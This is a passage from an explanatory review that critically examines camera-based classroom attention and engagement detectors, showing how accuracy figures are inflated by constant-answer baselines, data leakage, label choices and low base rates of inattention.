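An attention score can conflate four different things: where the head points, where the eyes point, what the student is attending to, and what she is learning. Cameras can measure the direction of the head and, less accurately, of the eyes. Attention is what the mind is working on, and people can shift it without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. Learning shows only later, in what the student can remember or do.

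A student can look at an equation on the board while planning her weekend. Both a heads-up counter and a perfect eye tracker would score her as attentive. If the student beside her has his head down because he is copying and annotating the same equation, the heads-up counter would score him as inattentive. An eye tracker would do better if it had the location of his notebook, but it could not distinguish notes from a drawing.

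The third student has just heard a question and is staring at the ceiling to work out the answer. People often look away from a face or a screen when they need to think. A more accurate eye tracker would only measure more precisely where the student is looking. To interpret the gaze, the software would also need data showing that a question had just been asked and how long this student usually takes to answer one.

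Some students habitually look in unusual places. *Altered interactive dynamics of gaze behavior during face-to-face interaction in autistic individuals* reports differences in gaze between autistic and non-autistic people during conversation, measured with an error of about 0.5°. An autistic student may listen closely without looking at the teacher, and a system trained on non-autistic people would give him a lower attention score. A student with ADHD may move and look around while following the lesson, or sit still and lose track of it, and a fixed rule about what attention looks like would fit neither pattern.

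Gaze direction does not always show what a student with a visual impairment is seeing. A student who has lost central vision may look slightly to one side of a word to read it. Others hold their head turned or tilted because of an eye problem, the subject of *Ocular-Induced Abnormal Head Posture* (2025). A camera that measures head angle may not distinguish a student who has turned her head to see the board better from one who has turned away from it.

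### The heads-up rate as a measure

The heads-up rate is based on the first of the four quantities but is used to draw conclusions about the other three. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe one system that calculates this rate in *Research on Comprehensive Classroom Evaluation System Based on Multiple AI Models*. They took 600 screenshots from classroom cameras, labelled about 26,500 students by hand as looking up or looking down, and trained a detector on the result. It scored 0.918 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a program finds and sorts the objects that people have marked. That is a good score for telling raised heads from lowered ones, but it doesn't measure whether the students looking up were listening.

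For each image, the program calculates a rate from the number of students looking up and the number looking down. It averages the rates over each minute and matches the minutes to a transcript of the lecture. A language model then classifies passages with a high rate as attractive and well suited to the students, and those with a low rate as the opposite. China Newsweek wrote in a headline that inattentive students look up only when the talk turns to friendship and dating. A system of this kind would give those passages the highest ratings.

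Xie and colleagues tried the system on a class of 35 in the history of advertising. On average, 19.39 students were looking up and 13.87 were looking down, so nearly two were not counted. They rated the students' learning performance as "good" because about 1.4 students were looking up for each one looking down. The leaked figure from Nanjing University, 92.63%, looks far better, but it came from a hall where four in ten of the expected students were absent. Neither number can be interpreted without a record of what the class was doing at the time, since a low rate of looking up is a bad sign during a film but is what the lecturer asked for during a written exercise.

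Other systems replace the two categories with a longer list of behaviours, which helps only if researchers interpret unclassified behaviour carefully. *Classroom Behavior Monitoring with YOLO An Empirical Study in Higher Education Settings* (2026) found that the most common behaviour was using a computer, at 28%, and that "distracting or unidentified" behaviours made up more than half, which it interpreted as a sign of limited concentration. But the software may fail to identify what a student is doing just because someone taller is blocking the camera's view.

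The rate may still be of some use to the lecturer. If most students look down within a minute, something has changed, and she will usually know whether they are writing down a definition she just dictated. An administrator who sees only the average for the term does not know this.

### Gaze in classrooms and group work

EduSense, an earlier system, used head orientation to measure how much of the class faced the whiteboard, the projector screens or the lectern. The thesis *Practical and Rich User Digitization* (2024) describes head orientation as "a coarse proxy for gaze attention". Estimating what each student is looking at should improve on this class-wide measure.

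*Can LLMs Reason About Attention?* (Platt, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Virginia Tech. The software extracts coordinates for each student's posture and likely gaze target from a video of the lecture, then deletes the video. A language model reads the coordinates minute by minute and describes each student's behaviour and attention. An hour of class takes about 2.7 hours to process, so the lecturer sees the results afterwards, as heat maps and timelines.

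Instructors reported "dead zones" in the rooms, where the system misread some students or missed them. A student who always sits in one of these spots will get the same wrong record every week, so this matters more than errors spread evenly over the class. The language model also had trouble with the layout of the room, and repeatedly labeled students who looked to the left as distracted when they could have been looking at a second screen. Platt and colleagues compared the model's account of changes in engagement with the recordings and found it reasonable, but their formal comparison with about 15 human raters was still under way.

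*Gaze to Insight* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on students at University College London, who worked in groups of four or five around a table. The researchers took one frame per second from about five and a half hours of video, 10,010 frames in all, and two of them recorded whether each student was looking at a fellow student, a laptop or something else. Both labelled the same 1,000 frames, and their agreement on these, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.784, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The software's overall F1 score was 0.829.

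The system did best on laptops, where about 90% of its labels were right. For fellow students the figure was between 71% and 74%, and for everything else only 36%. That last group was about 5% of all looks, so it hardly affects the overall score, but it includes some that a teacher would most like to know about, such as a student turning to the tutor for help or staring out of the window.

Liang and colleagues cite earlier research that links looking at peers with collaboration, and long looks at a personal device with individual work. In their own course, collaboration and individual work are hard to tell apart by gaze. The groups worked mainly in a shared online whiteboard that each student opened on a laptop, so a student looking at her screen may have been watching a partner draw.

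One answer is to give the software more context. Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Matters* that turning to talk to a neighbour probably means disengagement during a lecture but engagement during a discussion the teacher has asked for. Their system sorts students' behaviour into 13 actions, with separate categories for writing and for looking down without reading or writing. A language model then compares each student's sequence of actions with what most of the others were doing. In one example, a student who types steadily is classed as disengaged because the students nearby are not taking notes. That may be right if the student is answering messages, but the same rule would count against the only person in the room taking notes.

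### Detecting mind wandering

Mind wandering is a shift of attention from the task to unrelated thoughts. Detecting it is the hardest test of gaze as a sign of attention, because the eyes may stay on the page. Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* and estimate that students' minds wander for roughly 30% of study time. Mind wandering accounts for about 7% of the differences in learning outcomes.

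No measurement of behaviour or the brain identifies mind wandering with certainty, so the reference labels come from learners' own reports. Some studies interrupt them from time to time to ask what they were thinking about, which disrupts learning. Others have them press a key whenever they notice that their thoughts have drifted, which misses the lapses they don't notice.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues collected 14 datasets, five of them with gaze recordings, and ran the same classifiers on each. They always tested a classifier on people who were not in its training data. The table gives the results for gaze as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random moment of reported mind wandering above a random moment without it. Guessing gives 50%.

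| Learners | Task and setting | How they reported | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Videos on derivatives, laboratory | Pressed a key | 67.5% |
| 66 | One-hour lecture, laboratory | Answered questions | 61.8% |
| 47 | 40-minute narrative, at home by webcam | Answered questions | 62.2% |
| 111 | Reading, at home by webcam | Pressed a key | 50.6% |
| 95 | Educational video, at home | Answered questions | 47.9% |

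The figures are for the classifier with the best F1 score on each dataset. The best result comes from a laboratory tracker that took 1,000 measurements a second, and the results of two of the three home studies are no better than guessing. In the reading study with 111 people, the detector caught 90% of the moments when learners reported mind wandering, but only 37% of its alarms were right. Learners reported mind wandering in about 38% of all moments, so a program that raised the alarm every time would have done just as well.

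The laboratory data contain some signal, but not enough for a teacher to know that a particular student is daydreaming now. Bodonhelyi and colleagues think that false alarms at the present rate could frustrate learners with needless interruptions. They also left neurodivergent participants out of two of the gaze datasets to keep the comparison fair, so the results do not show how well the detectors would work for a student with ADHD. They mention a 2025 study in which fitting models to individual learners improved accuracy for neurodivergent groups.

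The detectors did better with recordings from just after students reported a lapse, which raised the AUC for the videos on derivatives from 67.5% to 76.7%. Learners who notice their attention drifting often go back over what they missed, and the researchers think the software detects this. Pressing the key to report a lapse may also have affected their eye movements. In either case, the software would be detecting that a student has recovered, which is useful for suggesting a passage to review but too late for a prompt to refocus.

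Only one of the 14 datasets includes a measure of comprehension, so researchers have rarely been able to study how gaze relates to both attention and learning. *On Task and in Sync* (Bühler, 2024) did so with 84 people who watched a lecture video and reported at intervals whether they were paying attention. If attentive viewers follow a lecture similarly with their eyes, the similarity between one person's gaze and the others' might measure attention. Attentive viewers did look at more similar places, but gaze similarity did not correlate with scores on a test after the video, while viewers' own reports of attention did predict those scores.

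## How to read a headline accuracy figure

Even the best mind-wandering detector was far from reliable when researchers tested it on new people, but reported accuracy is often much higher for classroom systems. *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (Ainebyona, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.5% accuracy for SCASED, a system built at Soroti University in Uganda. The system uses a small camera at the front of the room to take attendance by face recognition, then classifies each face as showing engagement, boredom, confusion or frustration.

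Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that match the reference labels, so at 89.5% the software matched the labels on about nine images in ten. To judge whether that is good, a reader also needs to know what the labels describe, who chose them, how many people are in the data, whether the same people appear in both training and testing, and what a program would score if it gave the same answer every time.

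### What a constant answer scores on DAiSEE

SCASED was trained on DAiSEE, the dataset used by the Strathclyde researchers and by most research on engagement from webcam video. Its 9,068 ten-second clips show 112 people in online lessons. Observers rated each clip from 0 (very low) to 3 (very high) on each of the four states that SCASED uses. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026) report in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* that the official test set has 1,784 clips of 21 people. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Ordinal Engagement Measurement* (2025) gives the number of clips at each level of engagement.

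| Engagement level | Test clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (very low) | 4 | 0.2% |
| 1 (low) | 84 | 4.7% |
| 2 (high) | 882 | 49.4% |
| 3 (very high) | 814 | 45.6% |

A program that ignored the video and always answered "level 2" would be right 49.4% of the time. Random guessing among four levels would be right 25% of the time, so comparing a result with random guessing makes it look better than it is.

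*PriorNet* (Vedernikov, 2026) lists 22 published results on this task, from 48.6% to 67.5%, and reports 69.1% for a new system. The lowest is slightly worse than the constant answer. PriorNet is about 20 points better than the constant answer, which is real progress, but it still gets nearly a third of the clips wrong. *ViBED-Net* (2025) reports 73%. Vedernikov warns against treating such a list as a strict ranking because researchers handle the labels and divide the clips differently.

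Small differences between systems mean little on this test set. PriorNet leads the next system by 1.6 percentage points, or about 28 clips. The 21 people in the test set have 85 clips each on average, so one person whose face is easier for PriorNet to classify could account for the whole lead.

Merging engagement levels makes a program that always gives the same answer look much more accurate. *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) points out that a scale with an even number of levels splits neatly into high and low engagement. After that split, 1,696 of the 1,784 test clips count as engaged, so a company could truthfully advertise 95.1% accuracy for a program that always answered "engaged" without analysing the clips.

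The clips a teacher would most want the software to find, those showing the least engaged students, are the rarest. *Class-attention Video Transformer for Engagement Intensity Prediction* (2022) counts only 57 clips at the lowest engagement level among the 6,787 DAiSEE clips available for training. *Affect-driven Ordinal Engagement Measurement from Video* (2021) also reports annotation mistakes in DAiSEE, so a system that judged engagement perfectly would be marked wrong on any test clip that was mislabelled.

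### Macro F1 and Cohen's kappa

Two common measures reveal when software gives the same answer for every clip. The first, macro F1, is calculated from precision and recall. For the label "disengaged", precision is the share of the software's "disengaged" answers that are right, and recall is the share of disengaged clips that it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

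The program that always answers "level 2" has a precision of 0.494 and a recall of 1 on that level, which gives an F1 of 0.66. Its F1 on the other three levels is 0, so its macro F1 is 0.17. The program that always answers "engaged" has an F1 of 0.97 for "engaged" and 0 for "disengaged", so its macro F1 is 0.49.

Papers do not always report macro F1. This useless program would score 0.97 if a paper reported F1 only for "engaged". It would score 0.93 on weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to how common it is.

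Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the accuracy. Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying, for each label, the share of clips that get it from the software by the share that get it in the reference labels, then adding up the products. For the program that always answers "level 2", chance agreement is 1 × 0.494 = 0.494, because the program gives that label to every clip and the observers gave it to 49.4% of them. Observed agreement is also 0.494, so kappa is (0.494 − 0.494) / (1 − 0.494) = 0. Kappa is also 0 for "always engaged", where both figures are 0.951, and for any other constant answer, however accurate.

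A detector that identifies some disengaged students can be less accurate than one that labels every student engaged. Suppose a detector finds half of the 88 disengaged clips in DAiSEE's test set and wrongly flags 5% of the 1,696 engaged ones. It makes 129 mistakes, while labelling every clip engaged makes 88. The detector's accuracy is 92.8%, but chance agreement is 88.5%, so its kappa is 0.37.

| Program | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa |
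|---|---|---|---|
| Always "level 2" (four levels) | 49.4% | 0.17 | 0 |
| Always "engaged" (two levels) | 95.1% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Invented detector (two levels) | 92.8% | 0.68 | 0.37 |

Kappa depends on how common each state is, so kappas from two different datasets are not strictly comparable. Like accuracy, it measures only agreement with the labels, which may be wrong.

Some real detectors resemble the invented one. Li (2026), in *Dimension-Specific Imbalance and an Adaptive Hybrid Label Strategy*, compared 11 models on DAiSEE, using different people for training and testing. Li notes that most earlier work on this dataset reported only accuracy. The model with the best average accuracy over the four states, 56.7%, found 10.9% of the clips in which observers had seen any confusion. Its accuracy on confusion was 68.9%, but roughly 69% of the test clips showed none, so a program that always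 answered "not confused" would have done as well. Li's figures imply a kappa of about 0.07.

Li had already chosen a model of that design for its accuracy and installed it in a real classroom for a trial with ten students. Only the later comparison showed how much confusion it missed. Simpler models labelled too many clips as confused. One detected 62% of the confused clips but also labelled 62% of the others as confused. None of the 11 models detected more than about 55% of the clips with the rarer state while also classifying more than half of the remaining clips correctly.

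Li's headline figure needs checking too. Li reports the highest average macro F1 of the 11 models, 47.7%, for a small model trained with a new way of grouping the labels. But that model's scores for the four states are 29.3%, 33.6%, 46.9% and 48.5%, which average 39.6% and would rank it fifth. For the other ten models, the reported averages match the separate scores or come close.

On engagement alone, the best macro F1 in Li's comparison was about 37%. *ViBED-Net* reports F1 scores that average about 67% across the four levels, including 80% for low engagement. The two papers differ far more on this measure than on accuracy. *ViBED-Net* may have improved greatly on the hardest part of the task, but a gap this large is also a reason to check how each researcher divided the clips.

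### When test data leak into training

Developers usually train software on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. Leakage occurs when information from the test part reaches the software during training, so the score partly measures memory. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) recounts that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found leakage in at least 294 papers from 17 disciplines. The types they distinguish include duplicates within a dataset, test items that are not independent of the training items, and features the software should not be able to use.

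With pictures of people, the main danger is that the same person appears in both the training data and the test data. Suppose a student wears red glasses, sits in front of a bookcase and looks bored in most of her clips. If some of those clips are in the training data, the software can learn to associate the glasses and bookcase with "bored", and it will do well on her other clips without having learned anything about boredom.

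Image models seem prone to this. Goyal and colleagues examined how CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, internally represents 300 frames from DAiSEE. The frames clustered by person and general appearance, and every cluster contained all four engagement levels.

Other fields have measured how much leakage raises scores. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) reports a study in which dividing brain scans by image instead of by patient raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (2022) compared the two methods on several collections of medical scans and found that dividing by image raised the score by 0.07 to 0.43, on a correlation measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The closest case to emotion recognition is research on micro-expressions, which are slight, involuntary movements of the face.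 When Varanka, Li and colleagues repaired the leaks in earlier evaluations in *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022), some models did no better than a random classifier.

The test data in public collections are not always independent of the training data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 standard collections of time series, such as sensor recordings, and found this problem in 41. In one of them, 37% of the test items were exact copies of training items.

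The right way to split data between training and testing depends on what the software is for. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* distinguishes recognising a state in people the software has never seen, which requires testing on new people, from recognising a known person, which requires testing on new recordings of that person. A school that buys a finished engagement detector needs evidence from tests on new people. If it first trained the detector on its own students, it could reasonably test it on the same students, but only in later lessons.

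### 89.5% on 276 images

Ainebyona and colleagues extracted ten frames from each of 138 DAiSEE clips, then split the 1,380 images into 1,104 for training and 276 for testing. They describe balancing the four emotions across the two sets, but they do not describe keeping all images of the same person, or even from the same clip, in the same set.

The counts show that they split clips between the training and test sets. Each clip supplied ten images, so if they had kept the clips whole, the number of test images for every emotion would be a multiple of ten. Instead, there are 82 for engagement, 68 for boredom, 71 for confusion and 55 for frustration. If they divided the images at random within each emotion, a typical test image had about seven of the other nine frames from its ten-second clip in the training set, all with the same label. People's faces change little in ten seconds. *Can Large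 Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes the same problem in a study of gestures. When researchers divide a collection at random by frame, each person's images end up in both the training and test sets.

The usual check against a constant answer does not detect leakage. Always answering "engagement" would score 82 out of 276, about 30%, so SCASED looks excellent by comparison. Its macro F1 is 0.89, and its kappa would be about 0.86. Leakage raises all these measures, and only the description of how the researchers divided the data can reveal it.

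The labels are also a problem. DAiSEE rates four states for each clip, but SCASED needed one, so Ainebyona and colleagues used the state with the highest rating. They print five example clips, all labelled "boredom". In four of them, boredom and engagement are both rated 2 out of 3. The software therefore learned to classify students as bored even when observers had rated them just as highly for engagement. The clip counts they list for the four emotions also add up to 154, not 138.

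Ainebyona and colleagues conclude that the model is reliable enough to analyse a class. They also ran the system with a live camera, but checked only attendance records in that trial, not emotions. The 89.5% mostly measures how well the software recognises frames very like ones it has already seen.

Chowdhury and Chowdhury (2026), in *Attention-Guided Dual-Stream Learning for Group Engagement Recognition*, report 96.2% accuracy in sorting groups of students into high, medium and low engagement. Always answering "low" would be right about 48% of the time. Their 5,916 ten-second clips come from only 21 sessions, which three cameras filmed from different angles. They divided the clips into five parts with the same mix of engagement levels and tested on each part in turn, but do not mention keeping all clips from a session in the same part. A test clip may therefore show the same group as a training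 clip a few seconds later, or the same moment from another camera, so the 96.2% may overstate how accurate the system would be on new groups.

Frame rate may also have revealed a clip's engagement label. Some low-engagement clips originally ran at as few as 2 frames per second, while no high-engagement clip ran below 22. Chowdhury and Chowdhury converted every clip to 30 frames per second to remove this difference, partly by duplicating frames. But half of their system analyses movement, and that half may have learned to detect duplicated frames, which would be much easier than judging a group's engagement.

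### 99.34% on posed faces

Nand, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Deep Learning Framework for Classroom Facial Expression Recognition*, present a system meant to show teachers their students' emotions. They trained it on a version of CK+ with 981 images in seven classes: anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. None of the images shows a student in a lesson. CK+ consists mostly of facial expressions that people posed in a laboratory, although the researchers describe the images as coming from a surveillance camera.

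One paper's abstract reports 99.34% accuracy, 90% precision and 87% recall. These figures don't fit together well because they come from different data. The 99.34% is the accuracy on the images used to train the software. Accuracy was about 90% on the 292 images held back for validation.

A model that always answered "surprise" would have scored 74 out of 292, or 25.34%. Two of the well-known models Nand and colleagues used for comparison, ResNet50 and VGG16, had exactly that validation accuracy. They had probably learned to answer "surprise" every time, so scoring higher than they did is only weak evidence that a model recognises emotions well.

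The study at first appears to have leakage through augmentation. Developers augment a small collection by adding altered copies of its images, such as rotated or mirrored ones. If they do this before dividing the data, an original can end up in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. Nand and colleagues write that they augmented the collection to 1,670 images and then divided it 70 to 30, which is the wrong order.

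Judging by the image counts, however, the researchers seem to have divided the original images first and then added one altered copy of each training image. The 292 validation images are about 30% of the 981 originals, whereas 30% of 1,670 would be 501. Taking 292 from 981 leaves 689 images for training, and adding one copy of each to the 981 originals gives exactly 1,670. If so, no validation image has an altered copy in the training data, and the mistake is in the description.

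Another leak is more likely. The 981 images appear to be three neighbouring frames from each of the 327 labelled recordings in CK+. If Nand and colleagues had kept the three frames from each recording together, the number of validation images in each class would be a multiple of three, but none of the numbers (40, 16, 53, 22, 62, 25 and 74) is. Some validation images would then be nearly identical to training images, and the 90% would be too high as well.

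### 88% for the state of a whole class

*Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested on 385 pupils aged 6 to 18 at three schools in Hanoi. The system labels each detected face with one of seven emotions and combines the results into a score for the class. It uses that score to assign the class one of four states: active participation, attentive listening, passive presence or disengaged. The paper reports 88% accuracy for these states.

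The reference labels describe visible behaviour. Three trained annotators watched five-minute segments of 300 classroom videos and applied a fixed rule:

- A segment was "active" if more than 60% of the visible students were speaking, raising their hands or working together.
- Otherwise it was "attentive" if more than 60% were, for example, following the speaker with their eyes or taking notes.
- It was "disengaged" if more than 25% seemed distracted or were chatting.
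- Everything else was "passive".

The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 on the one-fifth of segments that the researchers checked. The 88% therefore measures how well emotion labels from faces predict the way annotators classified students' behaviour under a clear rule. It does not measure whether the emotion labels were right or whether anyone was learning. Nguyen and colleagues concede that anger or sadness, which their system would count towards disengagement, may come from productive struggle with a hard problem.

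They tuned and tested the system on the same labelled segments. They tried 15,625 combinations of weights for the seven emotions, kept the ones that best matched the labels, and then looked for the best thresholds between the four states. They used cross-validation (repeatedly fitting the system to part of the data and testing it on the rest), but only on the ten best combinations, which they had already chosen using all the labels. They describe no separate set of classes for a final test. With only seven weights and three thresholds, the system can't memorise its data the way a large neural network can, so its accuracy is probably less inflated than SCASED's. Accuracy also depends heavily on smoothing the scores over time, and was 75.6% without it.

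Nguyen and colleagues do not say how many segments were in each state, so it is hard to estimate the accuracy of a system that always gave the same answer. Accuracy was 90.3% for active classes and 78.5% for disengaged ones. The overall figure of 88% is higher than the plain average over the four states, 84.8%, so the dataset must contain more segments from the states that the system recognises well. In a school with more disengaged classes, the same system would score lower.

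The paper also gives two contradictory versions of the thresholds. In one, a score above 0.64 means the class is participating actively, while in the other, a score of 0.64 or more means it is disengaged. The printed score distributions fit the second version, but the weights produce strange results under it. Happiness has a weight of 0.70, so a class in which the software saw only happy faces would score 0.70 before adjustments for confidence and smoothing, and the system would call it disengaged. Yet Nguyen and colleagues found that happiness made up 65% of the emotions in active classes. Another school could not rebuild the system from this description to check the 88% figure.

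### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can answer questions about an image without special training, so a school could show one a picture of a student and ask how engaged she looks. In June 2026, Goyal and colleagues presented a test of five such models: CLIP, BLIP-VQA, GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. They tried three prompts with each model. One gave only the rating scale, one described typical behaviour at each level, and one asked the model to describe the student's face and posture before rating her.

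For individual students, the study showed the models one frame from the middle of each of 300 DAiSEE clips. The sample included all 88 clips with low or very low engagement and 106 drawn at random from each of the two higher levels, so giving the same answer every time would score at most 35.3% on this sample instead of 49.4%. The study used a weighted kappa, which penalizes an answer more the further it is from the correct level.

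LLaVA-1.5 had the best result, with an accuracy of 39.0% and a kappa of 0.10. With a different prompt, its accuracy was only 5.3%. BLIP-VQA rated all 300 students at level 2 in response to one prompt, which gave it 35.3% accuracy and a kappa of 0.

GPT-4o's highest accuracy, 36.0%, came from the prompt that asked it to describe the student's face. It refused 98% of those requests on safety grounds, and Goyal and colleagues counted each refusal as "level 2". When they ran a different prompt three times, GPT-4o gave the same rating all three times for only 68% of the images.

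The models did much better on pictures of whole classrooms. On 1,168 such pictures from another collection, CLIP reached a kappa of 0.60 and GPT-4o 0.58, with about 67% to 68% of answers right. Giving the same answer every time would have scored 54.5%. Each model's figures come from the best of three prompts, picked by their results on the test pictures. With a prompt that gave only the rating scale, CLIP's kappa was 0.10.

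Goyal and colleagues used a rule to label the classroom pictures. Annotators had marked what individual students were doing, and the rule gave each behaviour a score: 0 for using a phone or bowing the head, 1 for leaning over the table, 2 for reading or writing and 3 for raising a hand. The average score of the marked students set the picture's level. A picture needed raised hands from at least three-quarters of the marked students to reach the top level, and more than half of the pictures reached it. A kappa of 0.60 shows that a model can detect raised hands and phones fairly well.

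Goyal and colleagues conclude that these models can judge a whole scene more easily than one student, and they suggest designing systems around the class. They may be right, but their two tests also use different kinds of labels. The classroom labels are based on visible actions, while the DAiSEE labels record observers' impressions of a face on a webcam. Separating the two explanations would require testing the models on individual students' visible actions, or on observers' impressions of whole classes.

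All five models are old (CLIP dates from 2021 and GPT-4o from 2024), and newer models interpret images much better. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models to Detect Attention in Educational Videos* (Becquet, Lallé and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash, on a task that also included gaze. Seventy undergraduates watched a seven-minute chemistry video while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, then rated how attentive they had been at particular moments. The researchers took the 20 seconds of video before each of those moments, marked the student's gaze point with a moving red circle, and asked the model whether the student was attentive.

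The students rated themselves attentive in 80.1% of the 1,033 segments, so always answering "attentive" would have been 80.1% accurate, with a macro F1 of 0.45. Gemini 3 Flash was 59% to 61% accurate, with a macro F1 of 0.48 to 0.50, depending on the prompt. Random guessing in the same proportions as the students' ratings would have reached a macro F1 of 0.50, and an older method trained on the same recordings reached 0.59. Giving Gemini five examples of each state instead of one made no real difference.

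Gemini also gave sensible-sounding explanations for its answers. Its stated reason for labelling one student attentive was that the circle had stayed on the hazard symbols for DDT for about 15 seconds. Becquet and colleagues see some value in these explanations but have not yet checked whether they are valid. Gemini's answers were so close to chance that a teacher would have no reason to trust an explanation just because it sounds convincing.

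Newer models do better when the label names something a camera can see. Abdelkawy and colleagues used two Gemini 2.5 models to label students' actions throughout two-minute classroom videos. The larger model, Pro, labelled about 70% of the video correctly, and the smaller one, Flash, about 57%. Both had trouble when actions looked alike or when a student's belongings extended into a neighbour's part of the picture. Better image recognition should reduce those errors, but it may do little for the chemistry students, because a picture of where someone is looking may not contain enough information to show whether they are paying attention.

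## How accurate the systems are in real classrooms

A system's warnings can be much less reliable in a classroom than in a test on stored clips, even if it makes no more mistakes per judgement. In the test, the share of clips showing an inattentive student is fixed, and the software judges each clip once. In a lesson, nobody controls how many students are inattentive, and the software judges each of them many times.

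### When few students are inattentive

Suppose 10% of students are inattentive at a given moment, and a detector is right 90% of the time about both the inattentive and the attentive. Among 1,000 students, it flags 90 of the 100 inattentive ones. It also flags 90 of the 900 attentive ones. Half of the students it flags are therefore attentive, although the detector is 90% accurate. The general formula is:

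share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

b is the base rate (the share of students who are inattentive), d is the share of inattentive students the software detects, and f is the share of attentive students it wrongly flags. The table varies only the base rate.

| Inattentive students | Flagged and inattentive, per 1,000 | Flagged but attentive, per 1,000 | Flags that are right |
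|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |

In a class of 30 with three inattentive students, the teacher would see five or six flags at a time, about half of them wrong. She can check them by looking at the students, but an administrator who reads the totals a week later has no way to do this.

Abdelkawy and colleagues filmed a half-hour lecture in a different course, with eight students who were new to their system, and divided it into 113 two-minute segments. Forty of these were disengaged according to the reference labels. In one version of the system, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the students' actions and a smaller language model then judged their engagement. This version detected 36 of the 40 disengaged segments but also flagged 28 of the 73 engaged ones, so 56% of its flags were right. If only 10% of segments had been disengaged, about one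 flag in five would have been right at the same error rates.

Most of these errors came from recognising actions, not from interpreting them. When people labelled the actions by hand, the weighted F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.88. Abdelkawy and colleagues used Gemini as a comparison for their own action-labelling model.

### Forty-five checks in one lesson

A system that checks once a minute judges each student 45 times in a 45-minute lesson. Suppose it wrongly flags an attentive student in 5% of checks, half the false-alarm rate of the detector above. If the checks are independent, about 90% of students who pay attention throughout will be flagged at least once (1 − 0.95^45), and the average across all attentive students will be 2.25 flags. In a three-hour exam, even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per minute would give an honest candidate a 59% chance of at least one flag.

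Real checks are not independent. A student whose glasses reflect the window at 10:05 is probably in the same seat at 10:06, so one error makes the next more likely. The table compares four invented patterns of error. All four have an average false-alarm rate of 5% and give attentive students an average of 2.25 false flags each.

| Pattern of errors | Attentive students with at least one false flag | Attentive students with three in a row |
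|---|---|---|
| Every check is independent | 90% | 0.5% |
| Each error lasts five minutes | 37% | 37% |
| One student in ten has a 32% error rate, the rest 2% | 64% | 7% |
| The same 5% of students get a flag every minute | 5% | 5% |

A cautious school might act only after three flags in a row. That rule almost eliminates false alarms if the errors are independent, but does nothing if each error lasts five minutes. In the third row of the table, students with the high error rate get about 14 false flags per lesson and the others about one. Roughly two-thirds of the high-error students would still get three in a row during the lesson. Waiting for repeated flags therefore removes random errors but leaves those caused by a student's face, glasses or seat. A school cannot work out from a single accuracy figure which kind of error its system makes.

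### From the laboratory to students' homes

Most researchers who detect mind wandering test their software only on people recorded in the same way as those in its training data. In *From the Lab to the Wild* (2024), Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues instead tested a detector under very different conditions. They trained it on webcam recordings of 135 American university students who read a scientific text in a laboratory and pressed a key whenever they noticed their minds had wandered. They then ran it on recordings of 15 Korean university students who watched an hour-long lecture video at home. The video paused every 40 seconds for the students to report on their attention.

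The detector classifies ten-second clips. A network already trained to sort faces into seven expressions turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network analyses how those numbers change over the clip. Bühler and colleagues tried several versions, and the table gives results for the one with the highest F1 score on the home recordings at the standard flagging threshold.

| | Laboratory, new students | Home, Korean students |
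|---|---|---|
| Clips with reported mind wandering | 30% | 17% |
| Mind wandering detected | 66% | 83% |
| Flags that were right | 35% | 22% |
| F1 for mind wandering | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| AUC | 60% | 66% |

The best F1 in the laboratory was 0.459, from a closely related network, compared with 0.352 at home. The lower base rate of mind wandering at home accounts for the drop. If the detector had kept its laboratory detection and false-alarm rates, and only the share of mind wandering had fallen to 17%, its F1 would have been about 0.31. The AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, was slightly higher at home.

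The detector performed almost as well at home as in the laboratory, but it was weak in both. It flagged about 63% of all the home clips, including 59% of those in which the students were paying attention. A program that flagged every clip would have had an F1 of 0.46 in the laboratory, as good as the best network, and 0.29 at home. Bühler and colleagues recognise this problem and rely mainly on the average precision over all possible thresholds, by which their detectors were moderately better than chance in both settings.

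Better software may not help much if mind wandering does not show on the face. Bühler and colleagues cite a study in which human observers judged the same laboratory clips and reached an F1 score of 0.406, about the same as the software. They take this as a sign that there is a limit to how accurately anyone can detect mind wandering from appearance.

The detector was more useful over longer periods. Bühler and colleagues compared the share of clips it flagged for each student with the share in which the student had reported mind wandering. The correlation was 0.58 in the laboratory and 0.48 at home. It rose to 0.8 at home after they lowered the threshold for a flag, but they made this change using the same 15 students, so the correlation would probably be weaker for others. Even so, a rough estimate of how often a student's mind wandered in an hour seems more achievable than a warning at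 the right moment.

### From recordings to live lessons

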